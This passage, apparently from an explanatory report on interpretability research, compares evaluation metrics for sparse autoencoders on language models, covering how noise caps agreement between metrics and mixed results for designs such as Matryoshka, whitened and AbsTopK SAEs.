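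The comparison of designs is just as mixed. With 65k latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The paper also ranks them best on sparse probing, but the release page describes them as only near the best. On reconstruction at an L0 below 100, they came fifth of seven, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Their lead on the other metrics often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

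The reversal is even clearer between two of the less common designs. P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the language model's loss.

Training details can also change a ranking. In December 2024, the SAEBench team reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved the ReLU training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the earlier SAEs looked good because a large share of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired. The metric hadn't changed in a way that would explain the reversal, and more evaluation seeds would not have exposed the problem.

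### Noise or different targets

Two metrics can disagree because they measure different things, or because noise hides the fact that they measure the same thing. Measurement theory has a standard way to estimate how much noise alone can do. A metric's reliability $r$ is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between SAEs. If two metrics have independent errors, the correlation between their scores is

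$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2} ,$$

so it can't exceed $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, apart from chance, even if the two measure exactly the same property. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, and it holds only approximately for rank correlation.)

This example uses isolation and SCR at $N = 20$. Chanin measured their reseed noise, which has standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.008 respectively. The spreads of the true scores below are made up.

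| SAEs compared | Spread of true isolation | Spread of true SCR | Reliability of isolation | Reliability of SCR | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Similar | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

For the first row, the reliability of isolation is 0.036² / (0.036² + 0.018²) = 0.80, and the cap is √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85. For similar SAEs, the noise is the same size but the real differences are much smaller, so the cap falls to 0.14. Noise alone could therefore explain the drop in average agreement from +0.44 to +0.08 between Chanin's two groups. Chanin averaged each score over many checkpoints before ranking the SAEs, which removes some noise, so the actual caps were probably higher than in this example.

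The cap on agreement holds only if the two metrics' errors are independent. The errors in cause and isolation move in opposite directions, so the two scores could have a strong negative correlation across similar SAEs purely because of these errors. TPP at $N = 10$ and at $N = 20$ use the same probes, so their errors probably move together, and the two scores could agree more than the cap allows.

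Noise is a less plausible explanation for the SAEBench trends. Automated interpretability improved with width for every design, and absorption got worse for nearly every design. Random errors would not produce such consistent trends across designs. Both metrics can be right, because a wider SAE can have latents that are easier to describe and also have more absorption.

Gupte and colleagues argue that reconstruction and sparse probing can diverge even without noise. If one latent in an autoencoder without a ReLU carries "French" and another carries "legal text", rotating both latents by 45 degrees and rotating the decoder to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A probe that reads both latents works as well as before, but each latent now carries half of each concept, so a probe limited to one latent does worse. In a real SAE, a ReLU and a limit on active latents rule out many such rotations,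 so the argument shows only that the two metrics can diverge.

The correlation of −0.4 between the two versions of sparse probing could be due to noise or to a difference in what they measure. They do have different targets, since a probe can combine the pieces of a split concept at $k = 10$ but not at $k = 1$. But training seeds also account for 71% of the variance at $k = 1$ and 45% at $k = 10$. Averaging over more seeds would separate the two causes, because it reduces disagreement due to noise but not disagreement due to different targets.

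### One score or several

Karvonen and colleagues designed the suite on the view that its metrics cover distinct properties, so they don't merge them into one score. Users want different things from an SAE, and the metrics differ in scale and noise. A single score could also hide trade-offs.

A recent result shows how much the choice of weights in a combined score can matter. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, rescaled activations before training so that they varied equally in every direction and their entries were uncorrelated. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without this step, and averaged the scores over both models and several settings:

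| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, *N* = 20 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, *N* = 20 | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening changes the TopK SAEs' scores on the five metrics by an average of about −0.002 in points but about +1% in relative terms. Whether it makes them slightly worse or slightly better overall therefore depends on the choice of units, which is unrelated to the SAEs themselves.

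### New SAE designs with mixed results

Sarawatula and Klindt recommend considering whitening as a default step when interpretability matters more than perfect reconstruction. The large gain in sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs supports this. SCR and TPP support it less strongly. For ReLU SAEs, SCR rose by 54% and TPP by 372%, but both started so low that the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below unwhitened TopK SAEs on both metrics. For TopK SAEs, neither change was statistically significant.

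Whitening improved SCR and TPP for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. One suggested explanation is that TopK SAEs may already get some of the benefits of whitening from their design. Another possible explanation is a difference in L0. The ReLU SAEs used the same sparsity penalties with and without whitening, but whitening changes the scale of the activations, so the same penalty can lead to a different L0, and TPP depends heavily on L0. The TopK comparison is fairer because TopK fixes the number of active latents.

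The two penalties that Jacquier and colleagues used in vision SAEs had smaller and different drawbacks. Both usually raised the MonoSemanticity score without hurting reconstruction, but their side effects differed. With 64 active latents on one image model, SigLIP2, the unpenalised SAE had 140 dead latents out of 8,192. The penalty on unselected latents lowered this to 83, and the penalty that concentrates activity on fewer latents raised it to 254. The second penalty also makes reconstruction suffer less when a user changes the number of active latents after training, which the first was not designed to do.

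In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) let latents take negative values and keep those with the largest absolute values, so a single latent can represent "male" when positive and "female" when negative. They report that this design beat TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on all seven of their probing and steering tasks, and they highlight a marked improvement on SCR.

SCR may favour such a design for a reason unrelated to how cleanly it separates concepts. If an ordinary SAE needs one latent for "male" and another for "female", ablating 20 latents removes 20 one-way directions, while ablating 20 two-way latents can remove the equivalent of 40. In that case, a comparison at equal $N$ allows the two-way design a larger edit, which explains part of its advantage on SCR.

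Chanin advised researchers in May 2026 to stop using TPP and SCR, but that November Gupte and colleagues applied both to SAEs for language models trained on their own output. They used sparse probing as their main measure and TPP and SCR as complementary evidence. Their main finding, which doesn't depend on TPP or SCR, was a disagreement between metrics. After they adapted the Pythia-160M SAEs to each new version of the model, reconstruction largely recovered, and so did probes that read all the latents, but probes limited to the top few latents stayed worse than in the matched model trained on real text. This suggests that the information was still present but spread over more latents.
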